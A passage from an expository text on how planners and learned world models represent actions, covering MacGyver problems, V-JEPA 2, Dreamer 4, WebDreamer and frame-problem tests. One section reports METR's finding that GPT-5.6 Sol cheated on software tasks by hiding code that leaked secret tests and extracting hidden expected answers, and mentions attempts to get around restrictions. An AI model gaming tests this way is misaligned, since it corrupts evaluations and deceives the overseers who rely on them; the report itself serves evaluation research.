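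### MacGyver problems

In 2018 Sarathy and Scheutz introduced "MacGyver problems", named after a television hero who improvises tools. An agent cannot solve such a problem until it extends its own description of the domain. The keyless room is an example if ramming would open the door. If the door is too strong and nothing else would work either, the task is impossible. A complete planner with the original five schemas reports no plan in both cases, so its search does not show whether extending the model is worth the effort.

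The planner can at least work out which extensions would help if they were true. One way is to remove a single precondition from a schema and search again. The five schemas have eleven preconditions between them, and in the keyless room five of the removals produce a plan:

- Push no longer needs an unlocked door, so the robot pushes the box straight into room 2.
- Go no longer needs an unlocked door, so the robot drives through it.
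- Unlock no longer needs the key.
- Pick no longer needs a key in the room, so the robot picks up a key that isn't there.
- Drop no longer needs the key in the robot's hand, so dropping it puts a key on the floor.

The first suggestion comes close to ramming, and a robot that tried it might discover that the door gives way, but the last is absurd. Telling a promising experiment from an absurd one takes knowledge of how boxes, doors and keys behave, which the eight atoms don't contain. A robot could try all five, but some experiments do damage, and the description has no atom for damage. The method also only loosens existing schemas, so it would never produce a suggestion such as looking for a window.

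### Descriptions written by language models

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, might supply this missing knowledge. A person could describe the keyless room in English and ask a model to write the PDDL. If the model adds a schema for ramming, or a window object and a schema for climbing through it, the planner's reachable set grows without anyone writing the addition by hand.

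The new schemas can be wrong in the same ways as a human author's. A parser will catch notation errors, and a planner will show whether the goal is now reachable, but neither can test whether the schemas are true, for instance whether the real door would give way.

Another approach is to have the language model write the plan itself. The plan may then include steps that the given description doesn't permit. In the keyless room, for example, it might be "ram the door with the box, then go through". A program that checks each step against the five schemas would reject this plan because none of them covers ramming. The rejection is correct if the task is a puzzle with fixed rules, but ramming the door may work for a real robot in a real room. The program can't distinguish a useful suggestion from a mistake because it checks steps only against the schemas.

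### Building a model for the case at hand

A model that covers everything an agent might ever need would be enormous. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people instead build a small model for each new situation, and they wrote a program that works this way. The program makes predictions and judgments rather than plans, but it addresses the same difficulty. An ordinary probabilistic model is limited to the variables its author included, while people regularly consider things nobody told them to expect.

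Let τ be the question together with the description of the situation, A the answer, and K everything the reasoner knows. The ideal answer would use all of K, but that takes far too much computation. Wong and colleagues replace K with a relevant part of it, K′, and then replace the question and K′ with a small model M:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

The first approximation is good only if K′ contains what matters, which is the relevance problem that Fodor raised. The program leaves this to a language model, in four steps:

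1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code. Some of the code refers to functions that do not exist yet.
2. It writes out background knowledge that seems relevant, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which.
3. It turns this into a probabilistic program, which defines the missing functions and states how likely different values are.
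4. A standard inference procedure runs the program and computes the answers.

In each of the first two steps, the language model generates and scores several candidates, and only the highest-scoring one goes on to the next step. A consideration missing from the winning background description is therefore likely to be missing from the finished model too.

Wong and colleagues tested the program on short stories about sporting events, with questions such as how strong an athlete is or who will win the next match. Their first experiment used detailed stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The second named the relevant variables but left the reader to work out how they affect each other. For the third, they asked people for new facts that would change their predictions, and then added these facts to the stories.

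In all three experiments, the program's answers were closer to human judgments than those of a language model working alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step. Wong and colleagues attribute this to dividing the work between a language model and a probabilistic program. Language models can draw on a wide range of knowledge, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that the models' internal picture of a situation is fragile, especially in problems unlike their training data. A probabilistic program keeps the reasoning consistent once the variables are defined.

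Agreement with people measures how humanlike the answers are, but people can be wrong about who will win a canoe race. The experiments also tested something easier than the keyless room. Even in the third experiment, the story mentioned the new fact, and the program had to work out how it fitted in. A robot facing the locked door would have to think of ramming when nobody had mentioned it. Once the program has written its small model, the inference procedure uses only the variables in that model, so if ramming is not among them, the robot needs a new model before it can consider ramming.

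## How a learned world model predicts the results of actions

Nobody has a simulator of the real room with the locked door, but a neural network can learn to approximate one from recordings. The recordings contain camera images and motor commands, without names for actions or facts. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the general form of such a learned world model as a probability:

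p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Given the current state and an action, a learned world model estimates the probability of each possible next state, observation and reward. An observation might be a camera image, and a reward is a number that measures success. Many systems predict only some of these. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules, predicts only the quantities its planner uses.

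### Encoder and predictor

Many current models have two parts. An encoder, E, turns an observation x into a latent state z, which is a vector of numbers. "Latent" here means that nobody has assigned the numbers a meaning. A predictor, P, takes the latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state:

zₜ = E(xₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. To predict further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into P with the next action. Researchers call the result an imagined sequence, because the robot doesn't move while the program computes it.

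*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind, built mainly at Meta and used to control robot arms. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. The encoder divides each camera image into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each square with 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in all. The encoder is useful because these numbers are easier to predict than pixels, even though the image itself has only about 197,000 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours).

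### Training

Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. The training program hid parts of each video, and the network had to predict the latent description of the hidden parts from the rest. Because it didn't have to predict pixels, the network could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

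An encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same description. To prevent this, the researchers used a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to compute the descriptions to be predicted.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. At each recorded step, the program measured the prediction error:

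error = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

The bars mean the average absolute difference between the numbers in the two vectors. Training adjusted the predictor's roughly 300 million parameters to make this error small. The formula omits the arm's position and the earlier steps of the recording, which the predictor also receives. The researchers added a second error term for predictions two steps ahead, so that mistakes would grow more slowly when the predictor works from its own output.

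The recordings had no labels for the task or for success, and they included failures. Failures are useful because the predictor also has to learn what follows from a bad action.

### One pass of planning

A planner can now compare actions without carrying them out. The user supplies a goal image g, and the program gives each candidate sequence of h actions a cost:

cost = ‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − E(g)‖²

The planner scores each candidate action sequence by the squared distance between the latent state that the model predicts at the end of the sequence and the latent state of the goal image. (Assran and colleagues again use absolute differences instead.) *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that only this distance determines which candidate ranks highest.

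Planners can't try every possible action sequence, so they often use the cross-entropy method. It draws random candidates, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. After several rounds, the planner uses the average of the final distribution as its plan.

Suppose the robot is in the room without the key, and the box is between it and the locked door. A ceiling camera covers both rooms, and the goal image shows the robot in room 2. To keep the example simple, an action is one number, the robot's speed toward the door for the next few seconds. The costs below are invented.

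| Speed (metres per second) | What the model predicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | the robot backs away from the door | 9 |
| −0.1 | the robot hardly moves | 7 |
| 0.2 | the box comes to rest against the door | 6 |
| 0.5 | the box hits the door, which holds | 6 |
| 0.8 | the door gives way and the robot stops in the doorway | 3 |
| 1.1 | the door gives way and the robot ends up in room 2 | 1 |

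The program keeps the two best candidates, 0.8 and 1.1. Their average is 0.95, so it draws the next six speeds around 0.95 and repeats the process. The final plan is to drive at the door fast. The program found this plan by predicting the results of motor commands, without a schema or symbol for ramming.

The model could make this prediction if the recordings included boxes hitting closed doors at various speeds, and some of those doors gave way. The search also has to try a high enough speed. If all six candidates had been slower than 0.7, the best ones would have left the box resting against the door, and the next round would have tried mostly gentle pushes.

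V-JEPA 2's planner searched one action ahead, testing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The arm then carried out the action, the camera took a new image, and planning started again. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data. A similar limit on the robot's speed could rule out ramming before the search began.

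### What replaces the schema

Each part of an action schema has a counterpart in this kind of system, but often a different source.

| | The five schemas | A learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the state | the author chooses eight atoms | training determines what the latent numbers represent |
| Preconditions | the author lists them | there are none, and the predictor gives a result for any action in any state |
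| Effects | the author writes the add and delete lists | the predictor estimates them from recorded examples |
| What stays unchanged | everything that isn't on the lists | the predictor estimates this too |
| Basic actions | the author names them | the designer fixes the motor commands |
| Goal | a few atoms | an image, or a reward |

The first row bears on the complaint that a planner depends on its designer's vocabulary. The locked-door model has no atom for the weight of the box, but a latent state might represent weight if doing so reduced prediction error. A single photograph doesn't show how heavy a box is, but a predictor that also receives earlier images and actions could estimate weight from how slowly the box moved when the robot last pushed it. The designer wouldn't have to add an atom for weight, but it would be hard to check whether the model had learned to represent it.

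The missing preconditions matter most in the keyless room, where the schema planner has no applicable action. A motor command is always applicable, so the predictor gives a result even if the robot drives into a locked door, and that result may be wrong.

The goal "robot in room 2" allows the box to be anywhere, while a goal image specifies everything the camera can see. If the image shows the box in room 1, a plan that takes the box into room 2 scores worse, whether or not the user cares about the box.

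### Robot arms and the need for subgoals

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a program trained to imitate recorded actions. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
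| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The model did this without any training in either laboratory, but for the last two tasks people supplied two intermediate images, one with the object in the gripper and one with the object near its destination. The planner worked toward the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked well.

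*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) explains why a planner like this needs intermediate images. To put a cup in a bowl, a robot arm first has to move to the cup and grip it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead rejects those moves and settles on a position that resembles the goal image, leaving the cup where it was.

A similar problem would arise at the locked door if the key were in the far corner of room 1. Driving to the corner takes the robot away from room 2, so each step raises the cost. STRIPS avoids this problem by working backwards from the goal to the key, but the latent planner has no preconditions to work back from. It might therefore find ramming the door, which starts with a move toward it, and never find the plan that uses the key.

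In PILOT, a video model takes a photograph of the scene and an instruction in words, and generates a short video of the task being done. The program uses six evenly spaced frames from the video as subgoals. A second network, trained to imitate demonstrations, proposes actions, and the cross-entropy method uses the world model to improve them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with four pick-and-place tasks, 20 trials each, and on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks with two stages each. For the real arm, the video model and the imitation network learned from the same 40 demonstrations. The world model also learned from about five hours of unstructured movement.

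| Method | Real arm | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| World model with the final goal image only | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation network alone | 13.8% | 38% |
| World model with generated subgoals | 55% | 22% |
| World model with generated subgoals and the imitation network | 68.8% | 60% |
| The same, with subgoals from an expert's run | not tested | 88% |

The planner failed every time when it had only the final image. In a simulated pushing task, it solved a third of the short problems and none of the longer ones, and starting its search from the imitation network's proposals did not help with the longer ones. The planner lacked the order of the steps. People supplied that order in V-JEPA 2, and a model trained on videos of the tasks supplied it in PILOT, so the planner did not derive "grip the cup first" from its own predictions in either case.

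PILOT also moves on to the next image after two actions, whether or not the robot has reached the current one. If a grasp fails, the program continues as though the cup were in the gripper. STRIPS needed PLANEX to catch this kind of error.

### Practising inside the model

A program can also use a learned world model for training. It practises on sequences predicted by the model and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what it currently observes. When it has to act, it follows this policy instead of comparing plans. The best-known programs of this kind are the Dreamer series. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. It needed up to 100 million steps of practice in the game itself.

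*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned Minecraft only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game itself. Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because the player has to gather wood, make tools and use each tool to get the material for a better one.

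Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. The program then learned to imitate human players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a certain item. Finally, it played inside the world model. This phase made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, and it penalized straying too far from human play.

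Two design choices kept the goal from distorting the predictions. The current task could influence which action the program chose, but not the world model's prediction of the result. A schema has this property automatically, since its effects don't depend on the planner's goal. During the second phase, the world model also learned only from ordinary stretches of play, because training it on selected successes could have made its predictions too optimistic.

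The program acts through 23 keys and buttons, each pressed or not, and 121 mouse movements. That allows about a billion combinations at each moment, and none of them means "chop down a tree" or "craft a pickaxe". Certain inputs produce those results in certain situations, just as driving fast at a door results in ramming it.

In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A program that started from a pretrained model of images and text and imitated the same players made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. No earlier program had found a diamond without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of items to obtain, so it did not have to work out their order itself.

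Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by asking a person to play inside it, with the model generating each frame. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model they tested. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill the scene with large structures the player hadn't built.

Learned world models raise the frame problem in a new form. Under the STRIPS assumption, placing a block cannot create a building, because no building is on the action's add list. A learned model has only a tendency to predict that most things stay the same, which it picked up from examples. Dreamer 4 is much better than Oasis at keeping things the same, but it works from the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason in its predictions.

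Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the model needed. They trained it on all the video but included the players' mouse and keyboard data for only 100 hours of it. This model achieved 85% of the improvement in accuracy of a model trained with all the action data on one measure of image similarity, and all of the improvement on another. In a second test, the action data came only from the game's main world, yet the model predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other worlds for which its training data included only video.

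This suggests that the robot at the door could use a model that might learn about breaking doors from videos of people and need only a few recordings of the robot's own movements. The Minecraft results are encouraging, but they were easier to obtain because every player in the videos used the same controls. A video of someone kicking in a door doesn't show what would happen if a robot pushed a box against it.

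### Predicting web pages in words

Language models can predict the result of an action and describe it in words. A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser, and many of its actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts the result of an action before it clicks.

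At each step, a language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the web page would change. It then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings of each result. In an example from a shopping site, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks on it, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

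Gu and colleagues compared this approach with an agent that acts without simulating. They also compared it with an agent that searches by actually clicking and going back, which works only on test sites that the researchers can reset.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Search by real clicks | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
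| WebDreamer | about 23% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

The language model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date. The gains are also modest, since WebDreamer solved only about five more of the 104 tasks in Mind2Web-Live. But the predictions did contribute, because most of the gain disappeared when Gu and colleagues had the model rate actions directly, without describing their results. Searching by real clicks did slightly better than WebDreamer but took about four times as long.

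Looking one action ahead worked best. When looking two or three actions ahead, the language model began to propose actions that were unavailable on the page it had just predicted. A planner with schemas cannot make this mistake, because it checks preconditions in every predicted state.

WebDreamer, like STRIPS, has a closed list of action types: click, type, hover, press keys, scroll and manage tabs. But the elements it can click depend on the current page, and it can type any text. An action type such as typing therefore has no fixed set of ground actions that a program could list in advance, unlike the locked-door problem, which has ten.

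Newer systems use language models trained specifically to predict the results of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones, web search and software engineering. Its model receives the history of observations and actions and writes the next observation. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the sizes of the arrays that the computer will run out of memory and print an error.

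### Whether language-model agents plan

WebDreamer's simulation is a separate step, so a reader can inspect the predicted page. Most agents based on language models just produce the next action, sometimes after reasoning in text. Researchers disagree about whether these agents predict results internally and choose between them.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, holds that models which generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle. However, researchers have found signs that a language model trained only on sequences of Othello moves represents the board internally. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions this evidence but cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what a given action would do.

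Tests of prediction and planning give the sceptics some support. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) had a small language model predict what happens in a text game where, for instance, pouring water on a seed grows a plant. Its predictions improved when a second language model wrote hypotheses about the game's rules and added them to the prompt, so general knowledge alone had not been enough. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models planned much worse as problems became more complex. Giving an agent a separate simulator may not be enough either, judging by the title of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026).

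None of this rules out planning by current agents. A system's world model can be accurate in familiar situations and poor elsewhere, and small models may lack abilities that larger ones have.

### Means that the task designers did not intend

Agents do find means that nobody listed for them, whatever the mechanism. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its set of software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

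GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

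The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. The highest figure also counts problems as solved when the model had only found the answers. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

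The spread still shows how often the available means differed from the intended ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had no action called "read the secret tests", but it could write and submit code, and some code reveals the tests, just as some ways of driving break a door. The designers of a STRIPS planner can exclude a method by leaving it out, but METR's task designers had to rely on instructions, security and scoring to exclude methods that the interface already allowed. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts to get around restrictions.

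This is weaker evidence about planning. Submitting code to learn about a test looks like a step in a plan, because it is useful only if the model can use the information later. But the model might have learned during training that this kind of trick tends to work, and repeat it without predicting anything. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, which fits either explanation.

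## Limits that learned world models keep

A planner with a learned world model can plan to ram the door even though nobody wrote a schema for ramming. Learning removes some limits of a hand-written model, since nobody has to choose the atoms or list an action's preconditions. Several other limits remain, but they now come from the training data instead of the author's list. The designers also still decide which outputs the machine has.

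### The action interface

V-JEPA 2 controls its robot arm with seven numbers, and Dreamer 4 plays Minecraft with 23 keys and buttons and a mouse. Training improves the predictions of what these outputs do but doesn't add new ones. Shakey's software had no command for pivoting about one wheel, and no amount of recorded data would have added one. A model can also learn about actions that its machine can't perform. If the training videos show people turning keys, the model may accurately predict what turning a key does, but a robot without a hand can't turn one. Similarly, STRIPS planned for Shakey to climb a box and turn on a light, which Shakey couldn't do.

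A fixed interface restricts an agent less when its outputs are small and general. Plans built from the five schemas can only combine picking up, dropping, unlocking, going and pushing. A keyboard with 50 keys allows about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 keystrokes, including short programs and messages asking somebody to open the door, even though it has no dedicated key for either. Similarly, a robot that can set its wheel speeds needs no separate command for ramming.

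A classical planner could have these small actions too. Its author could write a schema for pressing Enter with no preconditions, but the effects would be hard to specify. Enter starts a new line in a text editor, submits a form in a browser, and runs the typed command in a terminal. PDDL allows effects that depend on the situation, but a complete list would have to cover every program on the computer and every possible command. If the author left the effects out, the STRIPS assumption would imply that pressing Enter changes nothing, so the planner would have no reason to press it. The author of a schema for wheel speeds would likewise have to specify how each speed affects the box, the door and the lock. So the small actions help only if something else, such as a simulator or training data, supplies their effects.

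### What the recordings cover

A learned model predicts an outcome for every motor command, including commands unlike any in its recordings. Suppose the recordings contain hundreds of slow collisions with closed doors, and the door held each time. The model may then predict that the door will also hold at full speed, and the planner will rule out breaking through even though the robot could do it. If all the recorded doors were flimsy, the model may predict that a steel door will give way.

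In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of training data can matter. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them as lists of turns, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. They then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

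| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% valid | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first network had no examples of recovering from one. The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk network was about 17 times as large and learned from about 30 times as many routes. But size doesn't seem to be the main reason it handled detours better. A third network, as large as the random-walk one, learned from 31 million nearly shortest routes and handled detours no better than the first.

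A robot can collect random recordings too, but random commands rarely produce anything difficult. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a model of a simple shooting game on 10,000 rounds of random play, which was enough for that game. They pointed out that in harder environments an agent sees some parts of the world only after it has learned how to get there. They suggested alternating between training and collecting new data, and rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. A robot with that reward might ram the door because it could not predict the result. This would fill the gap in the data but might damage the door.

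Another approach is to estimate when a prediction is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes training several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning that they are extrapolating beyond their data. This method fails when all the models make the same mistake. For example, models trained only on flimsy doors may all make the same wrong prediction about a steel one.

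### Errors over many steps

A planner that looks far ahead feeds each prediction back into the model, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake spoils the rest of the sequence. The probability that it gets 100 steps right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and it drops below one half after 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the figure for 100 steps would be about 90%.

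*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that language models lose coherence in long tasks. The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. One mistake may put the model in an unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is more likely, while other mistakes correct themselves. For example, if the model places the robot a centimetre too far to the left, the error disappears when the robot drives up against the left wall.

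For quantities such as position, it makes more sense to ask how large the error gets. Let ε be the largest error the model adds in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an error that is already there. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

if L is not 1. With ε = 1 centimetre and L = 1.1, this is 16 centimetres after 10 steps and almost 12 metres after 50. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres, because each step shrinks the old errors. These are worst cases, but they show that accuracy over one step says little about accuracy over fifty unless one also knows L.

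*HorizonDrive* (2026) compares programs that generate driving video in 19 consecutive pieces, each continuing from the last. Images from a rival program, Self-Forcing++, differed more and more from real ones as the video went on. HorizonDrive's image quality stayed level for all 19 pieces because its training includes recovering from its own faulty output. Short tests might not reveal this difference. *LongForcing* (2026) states formally that a measure computed from the first few steps can't detect a failure that begins later.

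Other remedies change what the network predicts. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model of a small four-rotor aircraft that predicted latent states accumulated error more slowly than a comparable model that predicted the physical state directly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such strategies and concludes that they help but none eliminates the problem. No one seems able to guarantee a limit on drift in advance, and another survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), found no analysis among the works it covered of how fast drift could grow in the worst case.

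Schemas don't have this weakness, because a planner can apply a hundred in a row and get exactly the state the description implies. But the description can still be wrong about the world. If each real action had an independent 1% chance of failing, a hundred-step plan would also succeed only 37% of the time. Both PLANEX and V-JEPA 2's planner guard against such failures by rechecking the world as the robot acts.

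### Plans that work only in the model

A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, so rare mistakes matter much more than they would if it chose plans at random. Suppose it considers 1,000 ways of driving at the locked door, and only two would open it. The model correctly predicts success for those two but wrongly predicts it for five others. The model is right about 99.5% of the plans, yet five of the seven that look successful would fail. If the model also rates those five slightly higher than the two that work, the planner will always choose a plan that fails.

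Ha and Schmidhuber found an early example in their shooting game, where monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a small controller entirely inside the learned model. In some early runs, the controller discovered movements that kept the monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

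Raising a setting called the temperature makes the model's predictions more random. The table gives the average scores of controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers that scored highest in the model did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controllers didn't need a trick to score well. More randomness made tricks less reliable, and the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

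In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planning on Wall, a task much like the locked-door problem, in which a simulated agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM, a published world model, and drew 300 candidate plans per round for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan to see whether it worked.

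The plan worked in 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, in 39% after 30 rounds, and in 28% after a longer run of 60 rounds. The predicted cost kept falling even as the plans got worse. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real. It was 85% at round 10 but 44% at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

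The trouble came from the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. Long searches found plans that exploited this error with actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The ordinary measure of prediction error had looked normal even though the labels were wrong.

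Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, since the same thing happened elsewhere to a lesser degree. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but not on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On Wall, the model's predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

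Tian and colleagues had more success with a second network, which estimates the total action between two consecutive predicted states. The planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from this estimate. This raised success on Wall to 76% without correcting the labels, but brought no significant gain for the six combinations that already worked well.

Looking again after each action also helps. When the planner on Wall stopped after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from wherever the first one left the agent, it succeeded 88% of the time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual rewards in a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that short predictions and constant replanning explain it. But replanning works best when a failed attempt does little harm, and a robot that hits a steel door at full speed may be unable to try again.

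Planners exploit other kinds of model in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that robot controllers trained in simulators routinely exploit differences between the simulator and real physics. If a schema left out a deletion, so that the key was in both rooms at once, a planner could "solve" any task that needs two keys. Someone reading the schemas can find that mistake and fix it in one line. A network's mistakes are spread over millions of parameters and may show up only when a planner exploits them.

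### Persistence has to be learned

The plan for the locked door with the key has three steps. Picking up the key leaves six of the eight atoms unchanged, unlocking the door leaves seven, and going through leaves six. So 19 of the 24 predictions are that an atom stays the same. The STRIPS assumption gets all 19 right by default. If a learned model made each of them with 99% accuracy, independently, it would get all 19 right only 83% of the time, before counting the five predictions of change.

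Generated video makes such errors easy to see. Besides making fireballs vanish, the model of the shooting game couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room. In the long driving videos compared in *HorizonDrive*, the competing programs gradually changed the shape of the road, the colours or the contents of the scene.

Learned world models sometimes carry false facts forward. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested models that predict in words what a series of actions will lead to. When the researchers inserted an invented fact into a model's description of the situation, a model that worked step by step kept it in later predictions. The fact's effect faded in a model that reasoned about the whole series without feeding its own predicted states back in, and that model was also more accurate over long series of actions.

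Despite these failures, a learned model can predict events that the STRIPS assumptions rule out, such as monsters attacking or cars driving by themselves. But it has to learn from examples which things move on their own and which stay still.

### Testing language models on the frame problem

Language models have the same task in words. They have no transition rule, so they have to work out from context what an action changes. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well they do this. Each model played a guide in a city where ten things were happening, including an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, late trains, children playing in a square, and mimosa flowering in a park. The model had to say which facts mattered for a walk to the library and suggest a route. The prompt then added that construction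 had closed the path near the café and that the visitor also wanted to continue to a museum by train.

Thirteen models answered five times each, without examples to follow. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, including choosing the relevant facts and adapting to new ones.

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
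| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Nine small open models | 0 to 28 |

Oka concludes that some of these models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, and no person checked the grades. The only scenario came without a map, so no route could be right or wrong. All the models are now at least a generation old.

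The larger difficulty is that the test covers only an easy case of relevance. Fodor asked how a system could find what matters among everything it knows. Here, someone had already reduced the world to ten numbered facts, including ones about a dangerous building and some flowers. Even so, GPT-4o's answers varied on whether to ignore flashing windows in a distant building. The test also provides almost no evidence about the original problem of McCarthy and Hayes, because the model never has to work out what stays the same after an action. A closer test would give the model a description of a room and a list of thirty actions, then have it state where everything is at the end.

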